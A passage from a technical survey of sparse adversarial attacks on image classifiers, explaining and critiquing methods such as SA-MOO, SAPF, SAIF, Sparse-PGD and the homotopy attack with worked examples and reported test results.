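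Despite this second aim, SA-MOO has no magnitude cap. A change of −1 or 1 is as large as the whole image range, so every changed entry ends up at 0 or 1. Williams and Li chose the values −1, 0 and 1 so that the l2 norm and the count would decrease together, which let them drop the count as a separate objective. The attack can shrink a perturbation by leaving channels unchanged, but it can't make a small change to a channel. A capped version could use −ε, 0 and ε, but Williams and Li tested only uncapped attacks.

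SA-MOO needs few queries, at most 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 5,000 on ImageNet. Its advantage over Sparse-RS is modest. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, SA-MOO and a version of Sparse-RS with the same selection rule both succeeded on 44.2% of images, but SA-MOO changed 18.4 pixels on average and Sparse-RS changed 21.2. Removing crossover from SA-MOO made no difference, which suggests that its performance depends on mutation, an operation that Williams and Li adapted from Sparse-RS.

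Some of their other numbers are doubtful. If each change is at most 1, a perturbation of 24 pixels has an l2 norm of at most √72, or about 8.5, yet they report an average of 11.9 on that classifier. The published values may be squared norms. They also report that GreedyFool changed an average of 1,016 of the 1,024 pixels on a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Dong and colleagues reported an average of six on a different CIFAR-10 network, also without a cap, so the two studies can't have run GreedyFool in the same way.

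### When single-pixel rankings stop working

Ranking pixels one at a time suits attacks that need only a few large changes, but it ignores interactions between pixels, which matter when many small changes have to work together.

A hypothetical case with three entries, A, B and C, shows how the methods differ. Changing A alone by the maximum allowed amount raises the loss by 0.5, and changing B or C alone by that amount raises it by 0.3. Changing B and C together raises it by 1.2, which is 0.6 more than the sum of their separate effects. The label changes when the loss has risen by 1.0, and the attacker wants to change as few entries as possible.

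- SparseFool adds up the separate effects, expects to need all three entries, and changes all three.
- GreedyFool selects A first, then B, then C. Its removal stage finds that A is unnecessary, which leaves the best pair.
- CornerSearch ranks A first, but it also samples pairs without A. With only three entries, it soon draws B and C.
- Sparse-RS, with a budget of two, tests whole pairs and has no ranking to mislead it.

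These remedies work less well for larger sets of pixels. GreedyFool can remove a pixel but can't exchange it for a better one. CornerSearch samples 1,000 combinations of each size per ranking, which covers at most about a fifth of the 4,950 pairs in a list of 100 and a negligible share of the roughly 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20.

Croce and Hein's comparison of CornerSearch with their gradient attacks is still the most direct evidence, and the reversal on the standard CIFAR-10 classifier also occurred on other classifiers. They tested five classifiers for CIFAR-10 and five for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Without a magnitude limit, CornerSearch lowered robust accuracy further than PGD0 on seven of the ten. Under the σ-map's local limits, σ-PGD was stronger on all ten. The pixel budget was also larger in the tests with local limits on both datasets, so these results don't isolate the effect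 of the size limits either. Croce and Hein showed only pictures for the version with a uniform cap and reported no success rates.

When attacks could change 50 pixels to any colour on ImageNet images, Sparse-RS reduced a VGG network's robust accuracy to 1.8% with 10,000 queries, while CornerSearch reduced it to 18% with 600,000. Croce and colleagues tested CornerSearch on 100 images and Sparse-RS on 500, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Judging whole sets of pixels can therefore work better than ranking single pixels, even without a cap on the size of each change.

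Dong and colleagues' comparison of GreedyFool and SparseFool gives less support to the idea that outdated rankings do more harm under a tight cap. If they did, SparseFool's disadvantage should grow as the cap falls.

| Dataset | Cap | SparseFool, median pixels | GreedyFool, median pixels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 80.5 | 27 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet | 100/255 | 94 | 41 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | 615 | 222.5 | 2.8 |
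| CIFAR-10 | none | 13 | 4 | 3.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100/255 | 14 | 8 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10/255 | 128 | 34 | 3.8 |

The ratio rises slightly on CIFAR-10 and not at all on ImageNet. One possible reason is that smaller changes also make the linear estimate more accurate, which helps SparseFool. That a cap weakens single-pixel ranking in particular is therefore still an inference. It is plausible given how the methods work, but no test has varied only the cap.

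Judging whole sets of pixels doesn't remove the difficulty either. In Zhong and Liu's tests with circular patterns, Sparse-RS also missed a growing share of the vulnerable images as the cap was tightened.

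## How do attacks that separate the choice of pixels from the size of the change work?

PGD0 resets every pixel that its projection leaves out, so a pixel that becomes useful later must start again from zero. Another group of attacks avoids this by storing two numbers for each entry. A *mask* value determines whether the entry changes, and a *magnitude* sets the size and direction of the change. When such an attack drops an entry, it can keep the magnitude and reuse it later.

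### Splitting the perturbation in two

These attacks write the perturbation as a product, entry by entry:

δᵢ = mᵢpᵢ,

where the mask value mᵢ is 0 or 1 and the magnitude pᵢ can be positive or negative. The magnitude cap and the image range now apply only to p, which has to stay between lᵢ and uᵢ, the ends of the interval for entry i. The pixel budget applies only to m, which may contain at most k ones. If the budget counts pixels, the three channels of a pixel share one mask value.

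Writing the perturbation as this product of mask and magnitudes changes how the attacker searches, but not which perturbations are allowed. Every such product fits the joint budget, and any perturbation within that budget can be written as one by setting the mask to 1 on the changed entries. Finding the magnitudes for a fixed mask is an ordinary magnitude-limited attack on the selected entries, while finding the mask for fixed magnitudes means choosing k entries.

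The loss still ties the two together. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss at entry i of the altered image. By the chain rule, the gradient for the magnitude is mᵢgᵢ and the gradient for the mask value is pᵢgᵢ. For an entry with gᵢ = 4, this gives:

| Mask value | Magnitude | Gradient for the magnitude | Gradient for the mask value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
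| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient steps never correct an entry's magnitude while its mask value is zero, and if the magnitude is zero, the mask gradient doesn't show that including the entry would help. An entry with both at zero stays excluded permanently, however large gᵢ is.

A magnitude with the wrong sign is also misleading. At pᵢ = −0.05, the gradient for the mask value is −0.2, so an attacker who wants to raise the loss would leave the entry out, even though increasing that entry would raise the loss.

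### SAPF: turning a yes-or-no mask into a continuous problem

Fan, Wu and colleagues, in *Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization*, published an attack of this kind, SAPF, in 2020. For a chosen label t, it looks for the mask and magnitudes that

minimise ‖m ⊙ p‖₂² + λL(f(x + m ⊙ p), t) subject to mᵢ being 0 or 1 and Σmᵢ = k.

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, the first term is the sum of the squared changes, and k counts entries. SAPF has no cap ε on the size of each change, although the squared term discourages large changes and clipping keeps the altered image in the valid range. An attacker could add a cap by clipping the magnitudes to ±ε after each step.

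The problem mixes continuous magnitudes with yes-or-no mask values, which makes it a *mixed-integer* problem, and standard gradient methods can't handle the yes-or-no part. Fan and colleagues use lp-Box ADMM, a technique that replaces the binary requirement with two continuous conditions. For N entries, these are

0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and Σ(mᵢ − ½)² = N/4.

Together, the two conditions allow exactly the same masks as requiring every value to be 0 or 1. Inside the box, each mask value is between 0 and 1, so its squared distance from ½ is at most ¼. The N squared distances can add up to N/4 only if each equals ¼, which means that every value is 0 or 1. For a mask with two values, the box is a square and the other condition is the circle through its corners, so they meet only there.

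ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, deals with the conditions separately. It makes two copies of the mask, one for the box and one for the sphere, and repeats these steps:

1. It clips the box copy to values between 0 and 1.
2. It moves the sphere copy to the nearest point on the sphere.
3. It updates the mask itself by gradient descent. The objective includes the loss, the squared changes, and penalties for differing from either copy or for having a sum other than k.
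4. It updates a set of multipliers that record the remaining disagreement, so that a persistent difference pulls harder in the next round.

Suppose four mask values are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, with k = 2, and ignore the multipliers. These values already satisfy the box condition and add up to 2. Their squared distances from ½ add up to 0.34, but the sphere condition requires 1, so the sphere copy becomes about 1.19, 0.67, 0.33 and −0.19. The sphere copy moves 0.6 and 0.4 closer to 1 and 0, while the box copy keeps the other two values between 0 and 1.

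SAPF alternates between updating the mask and updating the magnitudes. It starts with every mask value at 1 and every magnitude at 0, and updates the magnitudes first. Every magnitude therefore receives a gradient, and SAPF builds an attack on the whole image before choosing which entries to keep. The risk is that a mask value later reaches exactly zero, after which its magnitude receives no gradient.

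The attack isn't guaranteed to converge, because gradient descent solves each part only approximately, though Fan and colleagues report that it always did in their experiments. It is also slow. They allowed up to ten rounds, each with 2,000 gradient steps for the mask and 2,000 for the magnitudes, and tried up to six values of λ, for a total of up to 240,000 gradient steps per image. Imtiaz and colleagues later measured 1,142 seconds per ImageNet image for SAPF and 15 seconds for their own attack.

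In the 2020 tests, SAPF succeeded on all 900 targeted attacks against an Inception-v3 network, using 100 ImageNet images with nine target labels each. On average it changed 56,218 entries, about 21% of the image, and its largest change averaged 0.037. C&W-l0, an older attack that excludes unimportant pixels from further change in each round, changed 70,885 entries on average, and its largest change averaged 0.058.

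Fan and colleagues chose k to match C&W-l0's sparsity, so the 21% doesn't measure how few changes SAPF needs to succeed. Imtiaz and colleagues ran a harder test, allowing at most 5,000 changed entries, and found that SAPF failed under every joint budget they tried.

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the largest single change fell as k grew, but the total change rose. The linear model predicts both results because each added entry has a smaller gradient.

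Separating the factors also makes it easy to add preferences about where changes go. One version of SAPF multiplies each change in the squared term by a weight that is high where neighbouring values vary little, which penalises changes in plain regions more heavily. Unlike the σ-map, the weights set no hard limit.

### SAIF: moving part of the way towards a corner

Imtiaz and colleagues drop the yes-or-no requirement and let mask values be fractions. Their limits are

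0 ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1, Σmᵢ ≤ k, and |pᵢ| ≤ ε.

The product always stays within the magnitude cap, since multiplying by a mask value never increases a magnitude. But it can exceed the pixel budget, because the mask's values can sum to k even when far more than k of them are non-zero.

If we ignore the image range, SAIF searches the convex hull of the joint budget. Every product of m and p within these limits has a total change of at most kε and no entry larger than ε in absolute value. Conversely, any perturbation δ with those two properties is the product of mᵢ = |δᵢ|/ε and pᵢ = ε·sign(δᵢ) at each entry. The search still isn't a convex problem, because even a loss that is linear in the image would contain the product of two unknowns, m and p.

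The search uses the *Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, an optimisation method from 1956. At each step, the algorithm replaces the loss with a linear estimate, finds the permitted point where that estimate is lowest, and moves part of the way there. Each factor's permitted set is convex, so the new point is always permitted and the algorithm needs no projection.

For a targeted attack, which lowers the loss, SAIF solves two linear subproblems. For the magnitudes, the best point is

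vᵢ = −ε sign(mᵢgᵢ),

so every magnitude heads for the end of its range that lowers the loss. For the mask, the best point z has a 1 at the k entries where pᵢgᵢ is most negative and a 0 everywhere else. If fewer than k of these gradients are negative, only those entries get a 1. Both factors then move by the same fraction η:

p ← p + η(v − p) and m ← m + η(z − m).

SAIF's published formula for v also adds the original image x, which would make sense only if p were the altered image instead of a perturbation. The algorithm listing restricts p to non-negative values, although the formula produces both positive and negative values. The stated constraints also omit the image range, so anyone who reimplements SAIF has to resolve all three points.

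The step size in iteration t is

ηₜ = 1 / (2^rₜ √(t + 1)),

where rₜ is a whole number. It starts at its value from the previous iteration and rises until the step improves the objective, and each increase halves the step. In the third iteration, η is 0.5 if r = 0 and 0.125 if r = 2. Because r never falls, the step sizes stay small after a difficult iteration.

Imtiaz and colleagues state a convergence rate of O(1/√T) for T iterations, taken from a general result on Frank-Wolfe with non-convex objectives. At this rate, four times as many iterations halve the bound on the remaining error, which measures how far the attack is from a point where no permitted direction lowers the linear estimate. Such a point can be a poor local solution, so the rate doesn't guarantee that the attack finds a successful perturbation whenever one exists. In the tests, SAIF typically settled after about 20 of the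 100 allowed iterations.

### One SAIF step on four entries

Suppose k = 2, ε = 0.1, and the loss is linear in the image with gradients −6, 5, −3 and 2. The best attack on two entries raises the first by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, which reduces the loss by 1.1. Suppose also that SAIF is in its third iteration with r = 0, so η = 0.5, and that all its mask values are 0.5.

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
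|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient g | −6 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Mask value m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Magnitude p | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Gradient for the magnitude, mg | −3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Target for the magnitude, v | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Gradient for the mask, pg | −0.3 | 0.25 | −0.15 | −0.1 |
| Target for the mask, z | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New magnitude | 0.075 | −0.025 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
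| New mask value | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The perturbation changes from (0.025, 0.025, 0.025, −0.025) to about (0.056, −0.006, 0.056, −0.019), which lowers the loss from 0.15 to 0.575 below its original value. The step improves the objective, so r stays at zero.

The mask moves towards entries 1 and 3, although entry 2 is more useful than entry 3. Entry 2's magnitude starts with the wrong sign, which makes its mask gradient positive. The step corrects the sign, but the next iteration still selects entries 1 and 3 because entry 2's magnitude is small. One iteration later, entry 2's magnitude is about −0.059 and its mask gradient is −0.29, more negative than entry 3's −0.26, so the attack selects entries 1 and 2.

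### How many entries does SAIF really change?

After this step, the mask values still add up to 2, but all four are non-zero, so the perturbation changes four entries instead of the two the budget allows. Each new mask is a weighted average of earlier ones, so an entry that SAIF selected only once keeps a small mask value afterwards. After T iterations, up to kT entries could be non-zero, plus those in the starting mask.

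Imtiaz and colleagues report success for perturbations with at most k non-zero entries, but their published algorithm has no step that reduces the averaged mask to k non-zero entries. Their percentages of changed entries for ImageNet match the permitted k divided by 268,203, so they don't show whether the perturbations stayed within that limit.

One of SAIF's CIFAR-10 results suggests that the count may not have been exact. Against a VGG-16 network with no effective cap, SAIF reportedly succeeded on 91.2% of images at k = 1, while CornerSearch needed to change a median of two whole pixels on another CIFAR-10 network. A success rate above 90% would be surprising if SAIF changed only one colour channel, but much less so if it spread a total change of 1 over many entries, which its limits allow.

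The attacker can fix this simply by keeping the k largest products and setting the rest to zero. In the example, this keeps entries 1 and 3 and shrinks the reduction in the loss from 0.575 to about 0.506. The attacker could then fix the mask at 1 on those entries and run a few more steps on the magnitudes, which would bring both changes to the full 0.1 and the reduction to 0.9. The result satisfies both limits, but entries 1 and 3 are still not the best choice.

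Rounding to whole steps of 1/255 would also remove some of the surplus. With a cap of 10/255, any mask value below 0.05 produces a change of less than half a step, which rounds to zero. With r = 0 throughout, an entry that SAIF never selects keeps about 0.3% of its starting mask value after ten iterations, so rounding would remove it, but an entry that the attack dropped recently might remain.

The small mask values left over from the averaging break the budget, but they also keep dropped entries from getting stuck. The formula for the magnitudes uses only the sign of mᵢgᵢ, so a mask value of 0.001 affects the magnitude as much as a value of 1. The magnitude of a dropped entry can therefore keep improving, and the entry can be selected again later, as entry 2 is in the example. If the mask value is exactly zero, the sign is zero too, and the formula shrinks the magnitude at every step.

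### The case for avoiding projection

Imtiaz and colleagues prefer Frank-Wolfe partly because it keeps the perturbation well inside the limits. They argue that projection produces points at or near the edge and can make a solution worse. Staying inside the limits may make the perturbation less visible. But in the linear model, the most damaging perturbation moves each selected entry by the full cap, so an attack that stays well inside does less damage than it could. Their tests compare whole attacks and don't isolate the effect of replacing projection with Frank-Wolfe.

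Two ablations each removed or replaced one part of the attack. Without the mask, the attack succeeded on every image at caps of 10/255, 100/255 and 255/255, but it changed every pixel, as expected when only the size of each change is limited.

The other ablation replaced cross-entropy with an older loss by Carlini and Wagner. On Inception-v3, targeted success was 97.8% with 600 entries and no effective cap, 98.3% with 600 entries and a cap of 100/255, and 89.0% with 3,000 entries and a cap of 10/255. Imtiaz and colleagues say cross-entropy reached 100% in all three settings, but their main results give 90.3% for the last one, so the actual drop there was 1.3 percentage points. They suggest that the Carlini and Wagner loss raises the target label's probability too aggressively, which makes it harder to adjust both factors together.

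They also considered merging the two factors into one perturbation, but kept them separate because a mask with values between 0 and 1 is easier to interpret as a map of vulnerable pixels.

### Sparse-PGD: ranking pixels by a stored score

Sparse-PGD returns to a binary mask with one value for each pixel. To make gradient steps possible, Zhong and Liu store a continuous *score* sᵢ for every pixel and set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores. Every perturbation the attack tries is therefore within the pixel budget.

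For the magnitudes, they use the standard step for attacks with a magnitude limit:

p ← clip(p + α sign(gradient for p)),

where the clipping enforces the permitted interval. The scores follow their own gradient, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1:

s ← s + β × (gradient for s) / ‖gradient for s‖₂.

The changes and the pixel scores have separate step sizes, α and β. In the tests, α was a quarter of the largest permitted change, and β was a quarter of the square root of the number of pixels, which is 8 for CIFAR-10's 1,024-pixel images. If the gradient were equally strong at every pixel, each score would move by 0.25 per step.

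Since small changes in the scores rarely alter the selection, their true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhong and Liu therefore calculate the gradient as if the mask were σ(s), a smooth function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. For a single-channel pixel, this gives

gradient for sᵢ = gᵢpᵢσ′(sᵢ),

where σ′ is the slope of σ. For a colour pixel, the contributions of the three channels add up. The function σ preserves the order of the scores, so it affects how fast they move but not which pixels have the highest scores at a given moment.

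A score keeps its value between iterations, so a pixel outside the mask can gain ground over many small steps, which PGD0 doesn't allow.

### What the unprojected gradient repairs

The gradient for a pixel's magnitude is mᵢgᵢ, which is 0 outside the mask, so pixels there still have the problem described at the start of the section. Zhong and Liu call this gradient the *sparse gradient*. It updates only the k selected pixels, so the others keep their random initial magnitudes, some of which have the wrong sign.

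The alternative, the *unprojected gradient*, replaces the mask value with σ(sᵢ), which is always positive. The magnitude step uses only the gradient's sign, so this factor has no effect, and every pixel, selected or not, gets an ordinary magnitude-limited step. But the gradient is computed on an image where the unselected pixels haven't changed, so for those pixels it only estimates the effect of a change.

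The two-entry example where PGD0 got stuck shows the difference. It has k = 1 and ε = 0.1, and the gains are 10δ − 40δ² for entry A and 9δ for entry B. Suppose the mask selects A, whose magnitude has reached the cap of 0.1, while B has a random magnitude of −0.05. The gradients at the altered image are 2 for A and 9 for B. Ignoring the factor σ′, A's score rises in proportion to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and B's score falls in proportion to 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

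- With the sparse gradient, B's magnitude stays at −0.05 and its score keeps falling, so the attack remains at A's gain of 0.6.
- With the unprojected gradient, B's magnitude rises by 0.025 per step. After three steps it is 0.025, and B's score now rises faster than A's, in proportion to 0.225. Once the magnitude reaches 0.1, the figure is 0.9. B eventually overtakes A, and the gain increases to 0.9.

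B may not stay selected, because once A is back at its original value, its gradient is 10 again and its score slowly catches up with B's. This matters little in practice, since Sparse-PGD stops as soon as the label changes.

The random resets can also solve this problem. They redraw the scores but keep the magnitudes, so B may enter the mask by chance. Once B is there, even the sparse gradient corrects its sign.

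The idea of the unprojected gradient comes from *network pruning*, which removes unimportant weights from a trained network. Some pruning methods give every weight an importance score and update the scores using the whole network, including weights currently switched off.

Li and colleagues' AutoAdversary also treats the choice of pixels as a pruning problem. A small trainable network produces the binary mask, and the attack adjusts that network and the magnitudes of the changes together. AutoAdversary caps these magnitudes, but it minimises the number of changed entries instead of using a fixed budget k.

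### Which parts of Sparse-PGD matter

Zhong and Liu added the parts of the sparse-gradient version one at a time. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against l1 attacks, changing at most 20 pixels, each to any value within the image range.

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate mask and magnitudes | 58.0% |
| The same, with continuous scores | 33.9% |
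| The same, with random resets | 18.1% |

Separating the choice of pixels from the size of the change alone made the attack weaker. The stored scores and the resets together cut robust accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The separation is therefore useful mainly because it allows a better way to choose pixels.

This ablation doesn't include the unprojected gradient, but Zhong and Liu compared it with the sparse gradient on 15 CIFAR-10 classifiers, using a budget of 20 pixels. The sparse gradient gave the stronger attack on nine classifiers and the unprojected gradient on five, and they tied on the standard network. On a classifier adversarially trained with PGD0, the sparse gradient reduced robust accuracy to 9.9% and the unprojected gradient reduced it to 21.6%. On the standard network with a budget of ten pixels, robust accuracy fell to 0.5% with the sparse gradient and 7.7% with the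 unprojected gradient.

So updating every magnitude fixes a real fault but doesn't improve the attack in every case. Zhong and Liu explain that the sparse gradient is better for refining the current selection of pixels and the unprojected gradient is better for exploring other selections, which is why sparse-AutoAttack runs both.

Sparse-PGD is also much less sensitive to its step sizes than one would expect from the analysis of PGD0. On the classifier from the ablation, robust accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 19.6% as the magnitude step rose from 1/16 to 1, and between 18.1% and 21.0% when the score step changed by the same factor. This is probably because Sparse-PGD has separate step sizes for changing the values and for choosing the pixels.

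SAIF was the weakest of three attacks in the same tests on a standard ResNet-18 with ten changed pixels. It left a robust accuracy of 31.8%, compared with 11.5% for PGD0 and 0.5% for Sparse-PGD. Imtiaz and colleagues had found PGD0 far weaker than SAIF on ImageNet. The reversal may be partly because Zhong and Liu ran PGD0 for 300 iterations instead of the original 20. It is also unclear whether SAIF stayed within the pixel budget, since Zhong and Liu state that they cut SparseFool's perturbations down to the budget but describe no such step for SAIF.

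### Sparse-PGD under a magnitude cap

To cap the size of each change, Sparse-PGD only needs to clip the magnitudes to ±ε as well as to the image range. In the 2024 preprint, however, every test with freely chosen pixels uses the full image range. Only the tests with fixed patterns, which Zhong and Liu call adversarial watermarks, use a lower cap (the circle of 208 pixels and a letter "A" of 1,747 pixels). The journal version, accepted in November 2025, keeps the same algorithm.

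To place a pattern, the attack stores one score for each possible position instead of one for each pixel. A position's gradient is the sum of the mask gradients of the pixels the pattern would cover there. This makes the choice much simpler, because a circle 18 pixels wide fits in 42,849 positions on a 224 by 224 image, whereas there are about 10⁵⁸⁴ ways to choose 208 of the image's pixels freely.

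With these patterns and caps from 8/255 to 64/255, the sparse gradient produced stronger attacks than the unprojected one in seven of eight comparisons. For the circle at 8/255, it reduced robust accuracy to 47.2%, compared with 56.4% for the unprojected gradient. Exploring many pixels at once probably helps less when an attack only has to choose a position.

Step sizes also matter more for patterns. When Zhong and Liu used a 5 by 5 patch to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against sparse attacks, a magnitude step of 0.0125 reduced robust accuracy to 26.7%, but a step of 0.25, which worked best for freely chosen pixels, reduced it only to 58.1%. Settings tuned on one kind of sparse attack may therefore not suit another, including an attack that chooses its pixels freely under a tight cap.

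## How does an attack that relaxes the sparsity penalty in stages work?

Unlike attacks with a fixed pixel budget, the homotopy attack, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2021, does not set the number of changed pixels, k, in advance. Instead, it adds a penalty λ to the loss for every changed entry. λ starts so high that no change reduces the total loss, and the attack lowers it in stages until the classifier gives the chosen label. "Homotopy" is the mathematical term for gradually turning one problem into another. The cap on the size of each change stays a hard limit throughout.

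### When is a change worth its penalty?

At each step, the attack replaces the loss with an approximation that it can minimise exactly. Let δ be the current perturbation, g the gradient of the loss there, and d the next perturbation. The approximation is

current loss + Σ gᵢ(dᵢ − δᵢ) + (L/2) Σ (dᵢ − δᵢ)²,

where L is a positive number, not the loss function. The first sum is the usual linear estimate. The second grows with distance and allows for the estimate's error. If L is large enough, the approximation is never below the true loss.

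Apart from a constant, this expression equals (L/2) Σ (dᵢ − sᵢ)², where sᵢ = δᵢ − gᵢ/L. So sᵢ is the change that an ordinary gradient step of size 1/L would propose. With the penalty added, the attack has two options for each entry:

- Returning the entry to its original value costs (L/2)sᵢ².
- Changing it costs (L/2)(sᵢ − cᵢ)² + λ, where cᵢ is the proposal clipped to the permitted interval.

Changing the entry is therefore cheaper if

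sᵢ² − (sᵢ − cᵢ)² > 2λ/L.

The left side is the gain from PGD0's projection, computed for a single entry. PGD0 keeps the k largest gains, while the homotopy attack keeps every gain above 2λ/L.

Leave the image range aside for now. A proposal within the cap needs no clipping, so the attack keeps it if |s| > √(2λ/L). For a proposal beyond the cap, the gain is 2ε|s| − ε², and the condition becomes

|s| > λ/(Lε) + ε/2.

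The cap therefore affects how large a proposed change must be for the attack to keep it. Suppose 2λ/L = 0.01 and the gradient step gives proposed changes of 0.60, 0.30, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.04.

| Magnitude cap | Smallest proposal that survives | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |

A tighter cap usually requires more changed entries, but the attack changes fewer entries if the penalty stays the same. A penalty tuned for one cap can therefore fail at another. To keep three entries at a cap of 0.01, the attacker would have to lower 2λ/L from 0.01 to below 0.0027. For very small caps, the threshold is close to λ/(Lε), so halving the cap nearly doubles the threshold.

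This follows from the same condition applied to a still-unchanged entry, which the attack changes if ε|g| − Lε²/2 > λ. A change capped at ε can lower the loss by at most about ε|g|, so a smaller cap shrinks the possible reduction but leaves the penalty λ the same.

The image range has a similar effect on individual entries. At a cap of 0.05, an entry with a value of 0.98 can rise by only 0.02, so its threshold for a rise is 0.26 instead of 0.125.

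The rule also favours changes of the full ε. A proposal within the cap has a gain of at most ε², which is 0.0025 when ε is 0.05. While 2λ/L is above ε², only proposals larger than the cap survive, and clipping reduces them to exactly ε. Smaller changes can survive only after λ has fallen.

Zhu and colleagues use an accelerated version of this step, called nmAPG, which Li and Lin published in 2015. It extrapolates from the last two perturbations, then applies the keep-or-reset rule. A check corrects extrapolations that don't lower the objective enough. Because nobody knows the right L for a neural network, the method tries different step sizes until one works.

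### Why a single penalty isn't enough

λ is hard to choose, and sometimes no value of λ gives the best perturbation with a given number of changes. Kanzow and Weiß (2025) note in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems* that every solution of the penalty form is the best perturbation with the same number of changes, but the converse doesn't always hold.

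Suppose two entries do little separately but a lot together:

| Entries changed | Lowest possible loss | Loss plus penalty, λ = 3 | Loss plus penalty, λ = 2 | Loss plus penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 11 | **9** | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 10 | **5.5** |

The best number of changes is zero for λ above 2.5, two for λ between 1 and 2.5, and three for λ below 1, so the count jumps from zero to two as λ falls past 2.5. On an ImageNet picture, a small reduction in λ could add thousands of entries at once.

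In convex problems such as sparse regression, lowering the penalty gradually works well because each stage starts from the previous stage's sparse solution. Zhu and colleagues found that this isn't reliable for neural networks. Even from a sparse starting point, nmAPG may end at a poor local minimum with many changed entries. They therefore limited how many entries each stage can add and gave a push to perturbations that make poor use of the entries they already have.

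### The algorithm

1. Find the starting penalty. The attack raises λ in fixed increments until one step from the original image changes nothing. It then lowers λ by a factor at a time until one step does change something, and multiplies the result by a constant.
2. Run nmAPG at the current λ, starting from the perturbation of the previous stage. If that perturbation had r changed entries, the attack keeps only the r + v largest changes after every step and resets the rest. The attacker chooses v.
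3. Stop if the classifier gives the chosen label.
4. Otherwise, compute the average size of the changes, ‖δ‖₁ / ‖δ‖₀. If it is no more than γε, where γ is a constant below 1, push the perturbation and use a small v in the next stage.
5. Lower λ by a factor and return to step 2.

The eight-entry linear example from earlier shows the effect of the limit in step 2. Its gradient magnitudes are 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2, and the attack needs a gain of 3.9. At a cap of 0.2, the gains from changing each entry are 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Suppose λ starts at 1.9 and falls by 30% per stage, and the term Lε²/2 is small enough to ignore.

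| Stage | λ | Entries worth changing | Total gain without a limit | Total gain with one new entry per stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 4 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

Both versions succeed in the third stage, but the version with the limit changes only three entries, the fewest possible, while the version without it changes four.

As Zhu and colleagues describe it, the limit keeps the entries with the largest absolute changes. In the third stage, the third and fourth entries have both moved by the full 0.2, so they tie, and the attack may keep the less useful one. Such ties should be common when the cap is tight, because many changes then reach it. Ranking the entries by gain, as PGD0's projection does, would avoid most of these ties.

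A small v also takes more stages. If v is 100, for example, a perturbation of 2,706 entries requires at least 28.

The test in step 4 checks whether the attack needs to change more entries. Suppose ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.8, and the perturbation has 300 changed entries with a total change of 9. The average change is 0.03, below the threshold of γε = 0.04. Raising all 300 changes to the cap of 0.05 would increase the total to 15 without changing any more entries. Zhu and colleagues also treat a low average as a sign that the search is stuck in a poor local minimum.

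The push minimises

w₁ × loss + w₂ × ‖δ‖ₚ,

with w₁ much larger than w₂, and ‖δ‖ₚ standing for the l1, Euclidean or l-infinity norm. It leaves out the penalty on the count and adjusts only the entries that have already changed. The attack runs ordinary gradient descent on this objective, with more steps when more entries have changed. The changes usually grow, which raises the average above γε. The push can't replace one entry with another. Only nmAPG can do that, in the next stage.

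### What the convergence guarantee covers

Zhu and colleagues cite Li and Lin's proof that nmAPG converges to a critical point of the penalty problem under mild conditions. The proof applies to a single value of λ and doesn't cover the sequence of stages, the limit on new entries or the push. Even a single stage differs from the method in the proof, because the limit on new entries changes the result of nmAPG's steps.

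Reaching a critical point is also a weak requirement when the objective counts changes. Kanzow and Weiß give the general rule that the penalty places no condition on the gradient at entries that are zero. In an attack, the gradient can therefore have any value at the unchanged entries. At a changed entry, it must be zero unless the entry is at the edge of its permitted interval and a descent step would move it outside.

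The original image is always a critical point, since it has no changed entries. It is also a local minimum, because even a slight change to one entry adds λ to the objective but barely changes the loss. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the attack returned the image unaltered. The evidence that the homotopy attack succeeds with few changes comes from experiments.

### The 2021 tests

Zhu and colleagues compared the homotopy attack with GreedyFool, SAPF and StrAttack, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018) had introduced in *Structured Adversarial Attack*. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against a small convolutional network with 80% accuracy, and 100 ImageNet images against Inception-v3. They used nine target labels per image and capped the size of each change at 0.05. Every attack reached 100% success, so they compared the attacks by how many entries each one changed and how long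 it took.

| Attack | Entries changed, CIFAR-10 | Entries changed, ImageNet | Average size of a change, ImageNet | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | Seconds, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyFool | 289 | 10,837 | 0.027 | 0.43 | 71 |
| SAPF | 518 | 54,743 | 0.002 | 100 | 1,590 |
| StrAttack | 546 | 55,410 | 0.002 | 143 | 2,243 |
| Homotopy attack | 165 | 2,706 | 0.041 | 23 | 517 |

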